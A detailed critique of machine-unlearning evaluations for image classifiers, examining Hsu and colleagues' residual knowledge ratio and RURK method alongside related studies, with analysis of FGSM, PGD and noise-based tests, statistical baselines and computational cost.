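Hsu and colleagues claim in their workshop paper that a retrained model does not recognise any of the residual knowledge that persists near a forgotten image. Xuan and Li's retrained models, however, recognise an altered copy of nearly every forgotten image. Both findings could be correct if they concern different copies. Xuan and Li's scores suggest that they searched for copies on each model separately. In their full paper, Hsu and colleagues searched only on the unlearned model, then tested both the unlearned and retrained models on the copies they found.

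An attack is transferable if it is computed on one model and also works on another. Hsu and colleagues relate their work to transferable attacks, citing *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* by Tramèr and colleagues (2017), and note that transferability remains largely unexplored for unlearning. But they do not correct the ratio r for imperfect transfer, which can move r away from 1 even when neither model remembers anything.

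Two linear models show how. Let w be the unlearned model's weights and v the retrained model's. A true-label FGSM step computed on the unlearned model changes the image by ε · sign(w), so it raises the two models' scores by

ε · w · sign(w) = ε‖w‖₁ for the unlearned model, and

ε · v · sign(w) for the retrained model.

If both sets of weights follow bell curves and have a correlation of c, the image moves on average c times as far towards the retrained model's boundary as towards the unlearned model's. For a CIFAR image with ε = 0.03 and c = 0.3, the distances are about 0.40 and 1.33. If both boundaries are 0.6 away, the attack crosses only the unlearned model's boundary:

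| Attack | Both models start | Gradient from | Unlearned model correct | Retrained model correct | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-label | Wrong, 0.6 from the boundary | Unlearned | Yes | No | Undefined (1/0) |
| True-label | Wrong, 0.6 from the boundary | Retrained | No | Yes | 0 |
| Wrong-label | Correct, 0.6 from the boundary | Unlearned | No | Yes | 0 |
| Wrong-label | Correct, 0.6 from the boundary | Retrained | Yes | No | Undefined (1/0) |

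In every row, the image is equally far from both models' boundaries, so the differences come entirely from the choice of gradient and attack. Real forgotten images would be at a range of distances, and some attacks would succeed on both models or neither. For attacks computed on the unlearned model, this would weaken but not remove the upward bias of a true-label attack and the downward bias of a wrong-label attack.

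This bias can differ in size between unlearning methods, which makes it hard to rank them by r. One method may leave a model whose gradients closely match the retrained model's, so attacks transfer well and r stays near 1, while another may change the gradients without leaving any more knowledge behind. Gaussian noise avoids this problem because it uses neither model's gradient.

### Two retrained models also disagree

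Even without a transfer bias, r needs a baseline, because two models retrained with different random seeds will recognise different copies of the same image. In the earlier example, where each model recognises either 90% or 30% of an image's copies, chance alone raised the mean ratio to 1.33. The ratio was above 1 for one of the four equally likely pairs of models, so Hsu and colleagues would count a quarter of such images as showing residual knowledge, even though neither model had trained on them.

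Hsu and colleagues write that more than 7% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images show residual knowledge at a radius of about 0.03. Two retrained models could produce the same figure by chance if their success rates differed on about 14% of the images and each model had the higher rate on half of those. The paper does not compare one retrained model with another, so it does not establish whether they differ this much.

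Its results for small CIFAR-5 allow a rough version of this comparison on unaltered images. Over three runs, the retrained models get an average of 8.33 of the 100 forgotten images wrong, with a standard deviation of 3.30. Another table lists a retrained model that gets 13 wrong. If that model is one of the three, the only whole numbers that fit are 13, 6 and 6. The accuracy ratio between two retrained models can then be as high as 94/87, or 1.08. The original model gets all 100 images right, so its ratio to a retrained model that gets 94 right is only 1.06. The ratio between two models that had not been fine-tuned on the forget set could therefore be higher than the ratio between the model that had memorised the set and a retrained model.

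Results are more stable on the full CIFAR-10 test, where the retrained models' error rate is 9.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. Two models one standard deviation on either side of the mean would have an accuracy ratio of about 1.01, compared with 1.10 for the original model. Chance therefore has little effect on overall accuracy on the 2,000 images, although it could still greatly affect the ratio for any one of them. Hsu and colleagues had already retrained three models for each of these tests, so they could have calculated r between them without further training.

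### Designing a fairer test

A better test would compare how far each model has to be pushed, using attacks computed on that model:

1. Train several models without the forget set, changing only the random seed, and run the unlearning method several times.
2. For each forgotten image that a model gets wrong, find the smallest radius at which a true-label attack restores the correct label.
3. For each forgotten image that the model gets right, find the smallest radius at which an untargeted attack removes the correct label.
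4. Repeat these measurements on test images of the same class that none of the models trained on.
5. Compare the unlearned models with the retrained ones, using the spread among the retrained models as the baseline.

The radii from steps 2 and 3 have opposite meanings, so we put a minus sign in front of those from step 2 to place both on one scale. A model scores −3 if it gets an image wrong and needs a change of 3/255 to recover the label, and −1 if it needs only 1/255. It scores +2 if it gets the image right and loses the label after a change of 2/255. Higher scores mean the model recognises the image more securely. If unlearning leaves residual knowledge, unlearned models should score higher than retrained ones on the forgotten images.

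The test images are necessary because unlearning can make a model easier to attack everywhere. Here are invented average radii, in units of 1/255, at which a true-label attack restores the correct label of mislabelled images:

| Model | Forgotten images | Unseen test images |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Unlearned, method A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unlearned, method B | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Both methods halve the change needed to recover the labels of the forgotten images. With method A, the same is true of images that the model never trained on, so the attack exploits a general weakness. With method B, only the forgotten images' labels become easier to recover, which is much better evidence that the model retained something about those images.

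The number of models matters more than the number of images, because all measurements on one model depend on the same training run. Even if unlearning is exact, a single unlearned model has a 1/6 chance of getting a higher average score than each of five retrained models. With five models of each kind, the chance that every unlearned model outscores every retrained one is 1/252, or about 0.4%.

All the attacks should also use the same number of steps and random restarts, and some are worth repeating with more. A search that is too short overestimates the smallest radius, possibly more for one kind of model than for the other. Training the extra models is practical for CIFAR-10, where Hsu and colleagues trained each retrained model for 137 epochs, but usually not for an operator who handles real deletion requests.

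### When the cause does not matter

Some deployers need to know whether an attack can recover a label, regardless of why it works. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a customer who opts out of a payment system that uses palm or face recognition. If an attacker can alter an image so that the system still accepts it as that customer, the customer may lose money, whether the system remembered their face or generalised from other people's faces.

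The cause does affect the remedy. If a retrained model would also accept the altered image, better unlearning will not help, and the operator would have to make the system more resistant to attacks in general or check each match against a separate list of enrolled customers. If only the unlearned model accepts it, retraining would solve the problem. A system that treats each customer as a class would resemble Xuan and Li's class-unlearning test, where the retrained models resisted the attack completely and many unlearned models did not. An attack-based test is therefore particularly useful for such a system, because a recovered label points to both a security problem and a failure of unlearning.

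Xuan and Li want their definition of robust unlearning to cover the removal of harmful or unlicensed content as well as private data. An operator who wants to stop a model from producing such content has reason to care about any input that brings it back. Xuan and Li's definition reflects this practical concern, and they acknowledge that even retraining may not meet that definition.

They tested this with a model that fills in the missing parts of photographs. After unlearning with a method called I2I, its output values for forgotten images differed from the original model's by an average of 7.6 brightness steps out of 255. An attack limited to 8/255 reduced this difference to 0.3. After unlearning with SalUn, the attack reduced the difference from 18.5 to 1.6. The unlearned models could still produce nearly the same pictures as the original model.

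This result is harder to interpret as a privacy leak, because the attack used the original model's output as its target. Someone who already has that output does not need to extract it from the unlearned model. The attack would show that an outsider could recover the missing content only if it worked without access to the original model or its output.

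## Do the experiments show that targeted attacks find more?

The experiments only partly show that targeted attacks find more residual knowledge than random noise. Hsu and colleagues tested the same unlearned models with Gaussian noise, FGSM and PGD. In one set of models, noise and FGSM give a residual knowledge ratio above 1 for most unlearning methods, while PGD does so for only a few. In another set, PGD finds residual knowledge where noise and FGSM give a ratio near 1. Hsu and colleagues do write that targeted attacks are more effective than noise, but they are referring to removing residual knowledge during unlearning, not finding it afterwards.

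### What they tested

In each of the three main tests, Hsu and colleagues removed half of the training images of a single class:

| Test | Network | Training images per class | Forgotten images | Methods compared with RURK | Alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-5 | ResNet-18 | 200 | 100 | 11 | Noise, FGSM, PGD |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 8 | Noise, FGSM, PGD |
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-50 | 1,300 | 650 | 3 | Noise |

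ImageNet-100 contains larger photographs in 100 classes, taken from the ImageNet collection. Each forgotten image had 100 altered copies at each radius. The noise tables cover eleven evenly spaced levels from 0 to 8/255 (about 0.031). PGD took ten steps per copy.

Testing with PGD takes far more computation than testing with noise. On CIFAR-10, 100 copies of each of 2,000 images make 200,000 copies per radius. Noise only requires labelling them, while ten-step PGD also requires two million gradient computations for each unlearned model at each radius. An operator would want a benefit that justifies the extra computation, such as finding residual knowledge that noise misses.

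The noise results are also easier to check than the attack results. Hsu and colleagues tabulate the error rates of several models at every noise level, whereas for FGSM and PGD they give curves and a short description of them.

### What the noise results add

The table shows a rough version of the ratio for the models in Hsu and colleagues' noise tables, apart from RURK. This version is the unlearned model's mean accuracy on noisy copies divided by the retrained model's. Hsu and colleagues instead calculate r for each image and plot the average, but dividing the means avoids the problem of tiny denominators. The Fisher method adds random noise to the model's weights, with more noise on weights that matter less for the retain set.

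| Model | No noise | τ = 0.0125 | τ = 0.0188 | τ = 0.0314 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy gradient descent | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Small CIFAR-5, original | 1.15 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| Small CIFAR-5, NTK | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Small CIFAR-5, Fisher | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The original model is a useful test case because it was trained on every image in the forget set and has not undergone unlearning, so a good detector should clearly separate it from the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, unaltered images already separate the two, with a ratio of 1.11, and noise raises the ratio to at most 1.18. The accuracy gap between the models is 10.2 percentage points without noise, about 15 at medium noise levels and 10.1 at the highest level. So noise adds little here beyond forget-set accuracy.

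Noise reveals more for NTK. Its ratio barely changes up to τ = 0.0188, then rises to 1.15 at the highest noise level. This is the paper's best example of noise exposing a difference that is small on unaltered images. But it is based on 100 images and a retrained model whose error rate varies a lot with the random seed.

For noisy gradient descent on CIFAR-10, adding noise to the images lowers the ratio from 0.96 to 0.12. A tester who looked only at unaltered images would miss this very large difference, but it isn't residual knowledge. The unlearned model is much worse than the retrained one at recognising the forgotten images when noise is added. It may be worse on other images too, but the noise tables cover only the forget set.

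These figures also seem to conflict with the paper's description of its curves. Hsu and colleagues write that noisy gradient descent suppresses residual knowledge less than RURK does, but in their table noisy gradient descent has the lower accuracy at every noise level. Both could be true, because a few images with very small denominators can keep the average of r high while overall accuracy falls sharply. If so, the curve for noisy gradient descent mainly reflects those few images.

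For ImageNet-100, the published error rates cover only unaltered images. The same division gives 1.10 for the original model, 1.07 for gradient descent on the retain set, 0.68 for NegGrad+ and 0.11 for SSD, the method that shrinks weights important to the forget set. Hsu and colleagues conclude from their noise curves that residual knowledge persists in larger models and that SSD does not fully suppress the parts of the network tied to the forgotten images. The claim about SSD is hard to reconcile with its error rate on those images, which averages 90% over three runs, compared with 13% for the retrained model. The standard deviation is 13.9 points, which is possible only if SSD got every forgotten image wrong in two runs and about 70% wrong in the third.

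### How many images have a ratio above 1?

Hsu and colleagues also count the forgotten images whose own ratio is above 1. They do this with Gaussian noise for one method on each of the two smaller datasets:

| τ | NTK, small CIFAR-5 (%) | Noisy gradient descent, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 3 | 1.85 |
| 0.013 | 11 | 8.50 |
| 0.019 | 26 | 9.30 |
| 0.025 | 39 | 8.10 |
| 0.031 | 48 | 6.95 |

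The zeros at the start of both columns leave out the images that only the unlearned model gets right, because the ratio is undefined for them. The zeros therefore overstate the evidence that noise reveals something that unaltered images do not.

For CIFAR-10, other tables in the paper are enough to estimate how many images this affects. Without noise, the retrained model gets 10.2% of the forgotten images wrong, the noisy-gradient-descent model gets 13.6% wrong, and the two disagree on 18.4%. Let a be the percentage that only the unlearned model gets right. The percentage that only the retrained model gets right must then be a + 3.4. The models can also disagree by both being wrong in different ways, on some percentage c of the images. This gives

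a + (a + 3.4) + c = 18.4, so a = 7.5 − c/2.

The images in a and c are all among the 10.2% that the retrained model gets wrong. Together they cannot exceed 10.2%, so c is at most 5.4% and a is between 4.8% and 7.5%. If the tables describe the same models, between 96 and 150 of the 2,000 forgotten images belong in the first row of the CIFAR-10 column, where the paper has none. The peak with noise is 9.3%, or 186 images. Most of the apparent rise could come from noise making the retrained model classify an occasional copy of an image correctly, so that the image's ratio is no longer undefined.

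The same reasoning gives 6 or 7 images for NTK on small CIFAR-5, so most of that rise to 48 needs another explanation. Some of it probably comes from ties. With very little noise, both models label all 100 copies of an easy image correctly, and the ratio is exactly 1. With more noise, one model might get 93 right and the other 92, which puts the ratio slightly above or below 1. For two equally good models, the share of images with a ratio above 1 would therefore climb from zero towards one half as the noise increased, even if neither had ever trained on the images. The NTK model does have a higher mean accuracy than the retrained model at every noise level, so its advantage over that particular model is real, but the 48% figure isn't a good measure of how large that advantage is.

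The paper's headline figure of over 7%, at a radius of about 0.03, also comes from the CIFAR-10 column. At that radius, the unlearned model's accuracy on the copies is about an eighth of the retrained model's. Both numbers can be right if the unlearned model correctly classifies nearly all the copies of a few images and almost none of the copies of the others. Those few images would count as residual knowledge even though the unlearning has removed far too much overall.

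The paper's table gives an error margin for each share, such as 9.30 ± 2.90. These margins match the standard formula for a percentage measured on 100 images, even in the CIFAR-10 row, which has 2,000 images. With 2,000 images, the margin for 9.30 would be ± 0.65. Neither margin includes the variation between training runs, which is the larger worry for small CIFAR-5.

### What changed with FGSM and PGD

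On small CIFAR-5, Hsu and colleagues report that most methods have an average ratio above 1 under both Gaussian noise and FGSM. Under ten-step PGD, which they describe as a stronger attack, the ratio is still above 1 for NTK, noisy gradient descent and SCRUB, but stays near 1 at every radius for six other methods. A tester using only PGD would therefore have flagged fewer methods than one using noise.

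Accuracy on unaltered images predicts most of the PGD result. The second column below divides each method's mean accuracy on the forget set, over three runs, by the retrained model's:

| Method | Accuracy ratio, unaltered images | Average r under PGD, as described |
|---|---|---|
| CF-k | 1.09 | Near 1 |
| SCRUB | 1.08 | Above 1 |
| Noisy gradient descent | 1.04 | Above 1 |
| NTK | 1.01 | Above 1 |
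| SSD | 0.95 | Exactly 1 |
| EU-k | 0.87 | Near 1 |
| Gradient descent | 0.84 | Near 1 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.82 | Near 1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.65 | Near 1 |

The three methods that PGD picks out all recognise more of the unaltered forgotten images than the retrained model does, although the difference for NTK is tiny. The five methods that recognise fewer all have a ratio near 1 under PGD. CF-k is the only exception to this pattern. It recognises almost every forgotten image, which is the clearest sign of failed unlearning, but its ratio under PGD is also near 1.

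The evidence in PGD's favour comes from the same 100 images. Hsu and colleagues trained RURK, their own method, with six radii from 0 to 0.1. They write that when τ is small, noise and FGSM give ratios near 1 but PGD can still uncover residual knowledge, and that PGD becomes much less effective at τ = 0.1. Here τ appears to be the radius used in training RURK, since 0.1 is one of the six training settings. It is unlikely to be the attack radius, because they say elsewhere that the standard RURK model has a ratio below 1 under PGD at small attack radii.

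PGD therefore finds something in these models that noise and FGSM miss, according to Hsu and colleagues. But the RURK models trained with a radius of 0 or 0.01 classify every unaltered forgotten image correctly in all three runs, while the retrained models get about 8% wrong. Forget-set accuracy alone would show that these two RURK models had not forgotten much, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that RURK fails to unlearn at these settings.

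This case also shows how loosely terms like "near 1" describe the curves. Hsu and colleagues describe the RURK model's ratio as near 1 and the original model's as consistently above 1. But if the RURK model gets every forgotten image right, as the original model does, the two ratios must be exactly equal when the images are unaltered. The curves may separate once there is some noise, but at very small radii they must start from the same point.

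On the full CIFAR-10, where the larger forget set makes the averages steadier, the discussion of FGSM and PGD covers only RURK. Its ratio stays close to 1 at small radii and falls below 1 at larger ones under all three alterations, so the attacks detect no more than noise does here. Hsu and colleagues also tried all three on small CIFAR-5 with VGG-11, an older type of network. They report that RURK has a lower and steadier ratio than noisy gradient descent, but don't say that one alteration found more than another. Their class-unlearning curves can't show whether attacks find more either, because the retrained model normally never classifies the forgotten class correctly, which makes the ratio meaningless.

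Targeted attacks find more residual knowledge in one comparison but not in another, and both comparisons use the same small forget set. Hsu and colleagues describe no case in which PGD finds residual knowledge that both noise and unaltered images missed. This result is weaker than a linear model would lead us to expect, since in such a model a computed step reaches about 44 times as far towards the decision boundary as noise does.

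### Why would a stronger attack find less?

Nobody appears to have tested the explanations that follow, but some fit the reported results better than others.

The simplest is a ceiling effect. If the attack pushes towards the correct label, it may succeed on nearly every copy for both models. When the unlearned model is right on 99 copies and the retrained model on 98, the ratio is 1.01, however different the two models were before the attack. Something like this happens in the sample-unlearning test from *Verifying Robust Unlearning*. On CIFAR-100, the SalUn model's accuracy divided by the retrained model's is 1.22 on unaltered images and 1.00 after the attack.

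A ceiling would explain the result for gradient ascent on small CIFAR-5. That model gets 41% of the unaltered forgotten images wrong, so a ratio near 1 at every radius means that even a weak attack must have changed its answers on many of them. A ceiling could also explain the result for SSD. On average, SSD gets five more of the 100 images wrong than the retrained model does, so at least some images have a ratio of zero before the attack, but its average ratio under PGD is exactly 1. The standard RURK model is also consistent with a ceiling. Its ratio under PGD is below 1 at small radii and returns to about 1 at larger ones, as it would if both models were approaching a perfect score.

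But a ceiling cannot explain the CIFAR-10 results, where the ratio for RURK falls below 1 as the PGD radius grows. Unless the same settings work very differently on the two datasets, something other than a ceiling affects the results on at least one of them.

One possibility is a floor effect, in which both models fail on nearly every copy. This could happen if the attacks push away from the correct label, but it is unclear whether they do. Two models that are each right on 2 copies out of 100 have a ratio of 1, just like two that are each right on 98. If both are right on none, the ratio is 0/0, and the result depends on how the code handles 0/0.

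Another possible explanation is that the gradients are uninformative, particularly for a method such as SSD that shrinks some of the weights. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient works as well as a large one until the computer rounds it to zero. If every entry were zero, PGD would never leave its random starting point. The attack would then be uniform random noise between −τ and +τ, with a standard deviation of τ/√3, or about 0.58τ, and the PGD curve for SSD should look like SSD's noise curve at a somewhat smaller radius. That curve would not normally be flat at exactly 1, so this explanation seems less likely than a ceiling or a floor.

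The ratio alone doesn't distinguish these situations, but the two accuracies used to calculate it could. Both would be near 100% with a ceiling, near zero with a floor, and similar to the results for noise if the gradients were useless. Hsu and colleagues publish the accuracies only for noise. The attacks also use the unlearned model's gradients, which can shift the ratio by different amounts for different methods, so even the three ratios above 1 may not reflect residual knowledge.

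### The puzzle of FGSM

On small CIFAR-5, Hsu and colleagues report that FGSM agrees with noise, while PGD differs from both. In a linear model, FGSM should instead agree with PGD, because both attacks end at the same point and noise falls far short of it. The networks may curve so sharply around these images that FGSM's single large step misses its target, or the result may come from how Hsu and colleagues ran FGSM.

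Standard FGSM gives the same altered copy of an image every time unless the target label changes. Hsu and colleagues choose a random wrong label when they search for altered copies to use in training. If they did the same when measuring r, 100 runs of FGSM would give at most one distinct copy for each wrong label, or four on small CIFAR-5 and nine on CIFAR-10. On small CIFAR-5, each copy would appear about 25 times, so an image's score out of 100 would depend on only four distinct copies.

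The settings listed in the paper do not resolve this, because the entry for FGSM is a command for PGD, possibly due to a missing line. If the entry is correct, the "FGSM" results came from some version of PGD, and the difference between the two sets of curves would be due to the number of steps or another setting that the paper doesn't give. However, training with FGSM gave clearly different results from training with one-step PGD, which suggests that FGSM was a separate procedure. The code for the measurements would show which procedure was used.

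### Evidence from class unlearning

Hatami and colleagues also tested unlearned models with FGSM and PGD, after removing one class. The scores are consistent with the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 images of the forgotten class and 9,000 of the others. The table gives the percentage that each model labels correctly under attack:

| Model | Forgotten class, FGSM | Forgotten class, PGD | Other classes, FGSM | Other classes, PGD |
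|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0 | 68.2 | 80.9 | 64.0 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0 | 80.2 | 66.2 |
| Distillation | 32.4 | 14.6 | 80.3 | 63.9 |
| SSD | 0.1 | 0 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| SalUn | 0 | 0 | 80.2 | 63.5 |
| Random labels | 0 | 0 | 80.1 | 61.9 |

The distillation method trains the model to copy the original on retained images and to spread its probabilities evenly over all classes on forgotten ones. Of the eight unlearning methods compared, including the paper's own, it is the only one that leaves more than one forgotten image correctly labelled. PGD, the stronger attack, finds less than half as many such images as FGSM.

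The likely reason is the direction of the attack. Hatami and colleagues do not state the target or the radius, but the original model is less accurate under PGD than under FGSM on every kind of image, which suggests that both attacks push away from the correct label. A stronger attack of this kind leaves fewer correct answers. If so, a score of zero means little for a model that already gets the forgotten class wrong, because the attack only pushes it further from the correct label.

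Xuan and Li get a different result when they push towards the original model's output. In their CIFAR-10 class-unlearning test, the attack recovers about 6% of the forgotten labels from the random-label model and 7% from the SalUn model, but both models score zero under the attacks of Hatami and colleagues. This contrast would be expected from the difference in attack direction, but the networks and training settings also differ, so direction may not be the whole explanation. For the ℓ₁-sparse model, Xuan and Li's attack raises recovery from zero on unaltered images to 98%, while a retrained model stays at zero. This is much better evidence for targeted attacks than anything in the sample-unlearning tests, because the attack reveals a large difference between an unlearned and a retrained model that unaltered images do not show.

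These experiments still don't show that a targeted attack finds more than random noise, because Xuan and Li compare attacked images with unaltered ones, and Hatami and colleagues compare two attacks. If 100 noisy copies of each image had recovered most of the ℓ₁-sparse model's forgotten labels, the noise test would have been enough, and it takes less computation. The geometry makes this seem unlikely for images far from the boundary, but neither experiment tests that prediction. Hatami and colleagues also used images from the test set, so their results concern what a model retains about a class rather than about the particular photographs it was trained on.

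### Beyond image classifiers

Xuan and Li test whether an attacker can make an unlearned image-generation model produce forgotten content again. For text-to-image models, they count an attack as successful if a classifier recognises the forgotten class in the generated image, and they also record how many steps the attack needed. They conclude that unlearning methods remain vulnerable in image generation even when the models pass the standard checks. However, the attacker can change the input without limit because only the output matters. A successful attack therefore shows that some input brings the content back, but not whether the model recognises slightly altered versions of a forgotten example.

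For language models, "residual knowledge" can mean something else. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, define it as information about whether a text belongs to the forget set that is present in the internal representations of both the original and the unlearned model. Suppose the original model's representations carry 0.9 bits of this information and the unlearned model's carry 0.4 bits, all of it shared with the original. The residual knowledge is then 0.4 bits, and the model has unlearned the other 0.5 bits. To estimate the shared part, they train a simple classifier on each model's last hidden layer and require the two classifiers to agree.

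Goel and colleagues report that models with more of this shared information tend to be more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct forgotten text. This gives some support to the idea that traces inside a model can help an attacker. But their measure uses no altered inputs, and its definition does not include a retrained model, which might also tell the two groups of texts apart by subject or style. A high score on this measure and a ratio above 1, as Hsu and colleagues define it, do not imply each other.

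## What do targeted attacks add to unlearning, and what do they cost in time?

Hsu and colleagues propose RURK, an unlearning method that penalises a model for correct answers on altered copies of the forgotten images. They made these copies with random noise or with one of two targeted attacks, FGSM and PGD, and compared each resulting model with a retrained one. They concluded that targeted attacks remove residual knowledge better than noise does, but take longer. Their measurements vary too much to support this ranking, and they give no running times.

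### How RURK works

RURK fine-tunes the original model to minimise

(mean loss on the retain set) − λ · (mean loss on altered copies of the forgotten images).

Both losses use the correct labels. Minimising the expression raises the loss on the altered copies, because that loss is subtracted, so the model becomes less likely to classify them correctly. The first term protects accuracy on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

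In principle, Hsu and colleagues want RURK to use only "vulnerable" copies, which are those the model still labels correctly. RURK would use a true-label attack to search for v of these copies within radius τ of each image, and would repeat the search after every update, because updates change which copies the model labels correctly. To save time, the default version skips the search and draws one Gaussian copy per image, whether or not the model labels it correctly. At first, most of these random copies are vulnerable anyway, since the original CIFAR-10 model labels more than 80% of them correctly.

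For each batch of retained images, the algorithm does the following:

1. Calculate the loss on the retained images.
2. Take a batch of forgotten images and calculate the loss on them.
3. Make v altered copies of each forgotten image and calculate the loss on the copies.
4. Subtract the two forget losses, each multiplied by its own weight, from the retain loss, and update the model to reduce the result.

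(The printed algorithm adds the gradient in the last step, which would increase the result. This is presumably a misprint.)

RURK's algorithm, unlike its formula, also penalises correct answers on the unaltered forgotten images. On small CIFAR-5, both penalties have a weight of 0.03. On CIFAR-10, the weight is 0.03 for the unaltered images and 0.00045 for the altered copies, which is 67 times smaller. This makes RURK's objective on CIFAR-10 close to that of NegGrad+, which is the same but without the altered copies.

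Hsu and colleagues report that NegGrad+ leaves more residual knowledge than RURK, and they take this as evidence that the penalty on altered copies works. But RURK also gives the unaltered forgotten images 30 times as much weight as NegGrad+ does, and it trains for two epochs instead of one. Either difference could explain the result. Running RURK on CIFAR-10 with no weight on the altered copies would show whether the penalty is responsible.

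Better evidence comes from small CIFAR-5, where Hsu and colleagues changed only the noise level. The retrained model misclassifies 8.33% of the forgotten images and has a test accuracy of 94.80%.

| τ used in training | Forgotten images wrong (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 95.10 | 5.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 94.63 | 4.97 |
| 0.02 | 2.33 | 94.27 | 2.90 |
| 0.03 | 5.67 | 93.83 | 2.60 |
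| 0.04 | 13.33 | 92.37 | 5.03 |
| 0.10 | 29.67 | 87.80 | 14.60 |

At τ = 0, the "altered" copies are identical to the forgotten images, and the model still recognises all of them after unlearning. This is probably because the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label, and its gradient with respect to that label's score has size 1 − p. When p is 0.999, the gradient is only 0.001, so the penalty has almost no effect. If noise lowers p to 0.9, the gradient is 100 times as large.

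The table also shows that RURK's results depend heavily on its settings. Increasing τ from 0.03 to 0.04 nearly doubles the average gap, and so does increasing λ by the same amount. With λ = 0.10, the model misclassifies 77% of the forgotten images and 15% of the retained ones. Hsu and colleagues' main results use the setting with the smallest gap, but calculating the gap requires a retrained model. An operator without one would have to choose τ and λ some other way.

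### Noise compared with attacks

The claim about targeted attacks is based on a comparison using the same 100 forgotten images. Each method makes one copy per image at τ = 0.03, and the number after "PGD" is the number of steps. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

| Copies made with | Forgotten images wrong (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Forgotten images called "unseen" (%) | Average gap | Relearning time (epochs) |
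|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.67 | 93.83 | 33.33 ± 12.26 | 2.60 | 2.00 |
| FGSM | 4.33 | 94.17 | 28.67 ± 11.79 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| PGD 1 | 12.33 | 92.53 | 46.67 ± 14.61 | 6.77 | 1.67 |
| PGD 5 | 2.00 | 94.07 | 27.33 ± 13.67 | 1.88 | 1.00 |
| PGD 10 | 0.67 | 94.57 | 20.00 ± 11.31 | 3.73 | 1.00 |
| Retrained model | 8.33 | 94.80 | 27.00 ± 5.66 | 0.00 | 3.33 |

FGSM and five-step PGD have smaller average gaps than noise, while one-step and ten-step PGD have larger ones. Hsu and colleagues base their conclusion on the membership inference scores of FGSM and five-step PGD, which are close to the retrained model's 27%. These scores also determine the ranking by average gap. If we average only the three differences other than membership inference, noise comes closest to the retrained model with a gap of 1.36, followed by FGSM at 1.63 and the three versions of PGD at 2.39 to 2.64.

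The membership scores vary by 11 to 15 points between runs, far more than the differences between FGSM, five-step PGD and noise. The individual scores for five-step PGD can be worked out from their mean and standard deviation. With 100 forgotten images, each run's score should be a whole number, and only 37, 37 and 8 fit. Each of these runs is at least 10 points from the retrained model's average, and their mean distance from it is 13 points. Hsu and colleagues report a difference of 0.33 because they average the scores before subtracting, which lets high and low runs cancel out.

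For FGSM, the only scores that fit the reported figures are 37, 37 and 12. Their mean distance from the retrained model's average is 11.7 points, not the reported 1.67. Two sets of scores fit the figures for noise, with mean distances of 12.3 and 13.7 points. By this measure, FGSM, five-step PGD and noise perform almost equally. For both FGSM and five-step PGD, two of the three runs also have identical scores, so the runs may not be fully independent evidence.

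However, targeted attacks do worse than noise on relearning time. Models trained with FGSM or with five or ten steps of PGD relearn the forget set in one epoch, while models trained with noise take two and the retrained model takes more than three. Elsewhere, Hsu and colleagues treat fast relearning as a sign that a model has retained knowledge.

The comparison may still be unfair to the attacks, because it uses values of τ and λ that work well for noise. FGSM and PGD might have done better with values chosen for them. The table also gives only the standard measures on unaltered images, although the conclusion is about residual knowledge. Hsu and colleagues do not report residual knowledge ratios for the versions of RURK trained with FGSM or PGD.

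### Why more steps removed less

As the number of PGD steps rises from one to ten, the share of forget-set images that the model misclassifies falls from 12.33% to 0.67%, so almost nothing has been unlearned at ten steps. This is surprising if a stronger attack is supposed to find more residual knowledge for RURK to remove.

The gradient of the loss may explain this. An attack that raises the probability of the correct label finds the copies that the model recognises most confidently. These copies may be the most vulnerable, but they also have the smallest gradient. If ten steps raise the probability from 0.99 to 0.9999, the penalty's effect falls to a hundredth of what it was. Training would then work better with copies that the model barely recognises.

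This explanation doesn't account for noise. One-step PGD starts at a random point within about 8/255 of the image and takes a single step of 2/255, so most of the change is random. The random part has a straight-line length of about 0.96, and the step about 0.43. But in a linear model whose weights follow a bell curve, the step moves the image about 0.35 in the direction that most raises the correct label's score, while the random part typically moves it only 0.017 either way along that direction. One-step PGD should therefore act like a weak attack, with results between those for noise and those for five-step PGD. Instead, it makes the model misclassify about twice as many forgotten images as noise does.

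A difference in the penalty could explain this. In one of Hsu and colleagues' two descriptions, RURK with FGSM or PGD trains the model to give each copy a random wrong label, whereas RURK with noise only lowers the probability of the correct label. The gradient towards a wrong label is large even when the model is confident. If the experiment followed this description, it changed both the copies and the penalty, so we can't tell which caused the differences.

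### Counting the cost

We can estimate the running time by counting how often the network has to process a batch. One pass here means calculating the outputs and then the gradients. RURK needs one pass for the retained images and one for the unaltered forgotten images. Each altered copy needs K passes for an attack with K steps, plus one for training on the result. The total per batch is

2 + v(1 + K).

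Noise has K = 0 because it needs no gradients. In the table below, one unit is the time that one epoch of ordinary training on the retain set takes. The estimates assume one copy per image, two epochs of RURK, and the 137 epochs that Hsu and colleagues used for retraining on CIFAR-10.

| Procedure | Passes per batch | Total cost (units) | Share of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RURK with noise | 3 | 6 | 4% |
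| RURK with FGSM or PGD 1 | 4 | 8 | 6% |
| RURK with PGD 5 | 8 | 16 | 12% |
| RURK with PGD 10 | 13 | 26 | 19% |
| Retraining | 1 | 137 | 100% |

Ten-step PGD takes more than four times as long as random noise, but FGSM takes only a third longer. For comparison, NegGrad+ takes about 2 units of time and gradient descent on the retain set takes 10.

These are rough estimates. Skipping the gradients for the network's weights during the search might reduce ten-step PGD to about 19 units. Hsu and colleagues list two epochs for RURK in their general settings but one in their comparison of noise and attacks, and using one would halve every RURK total.

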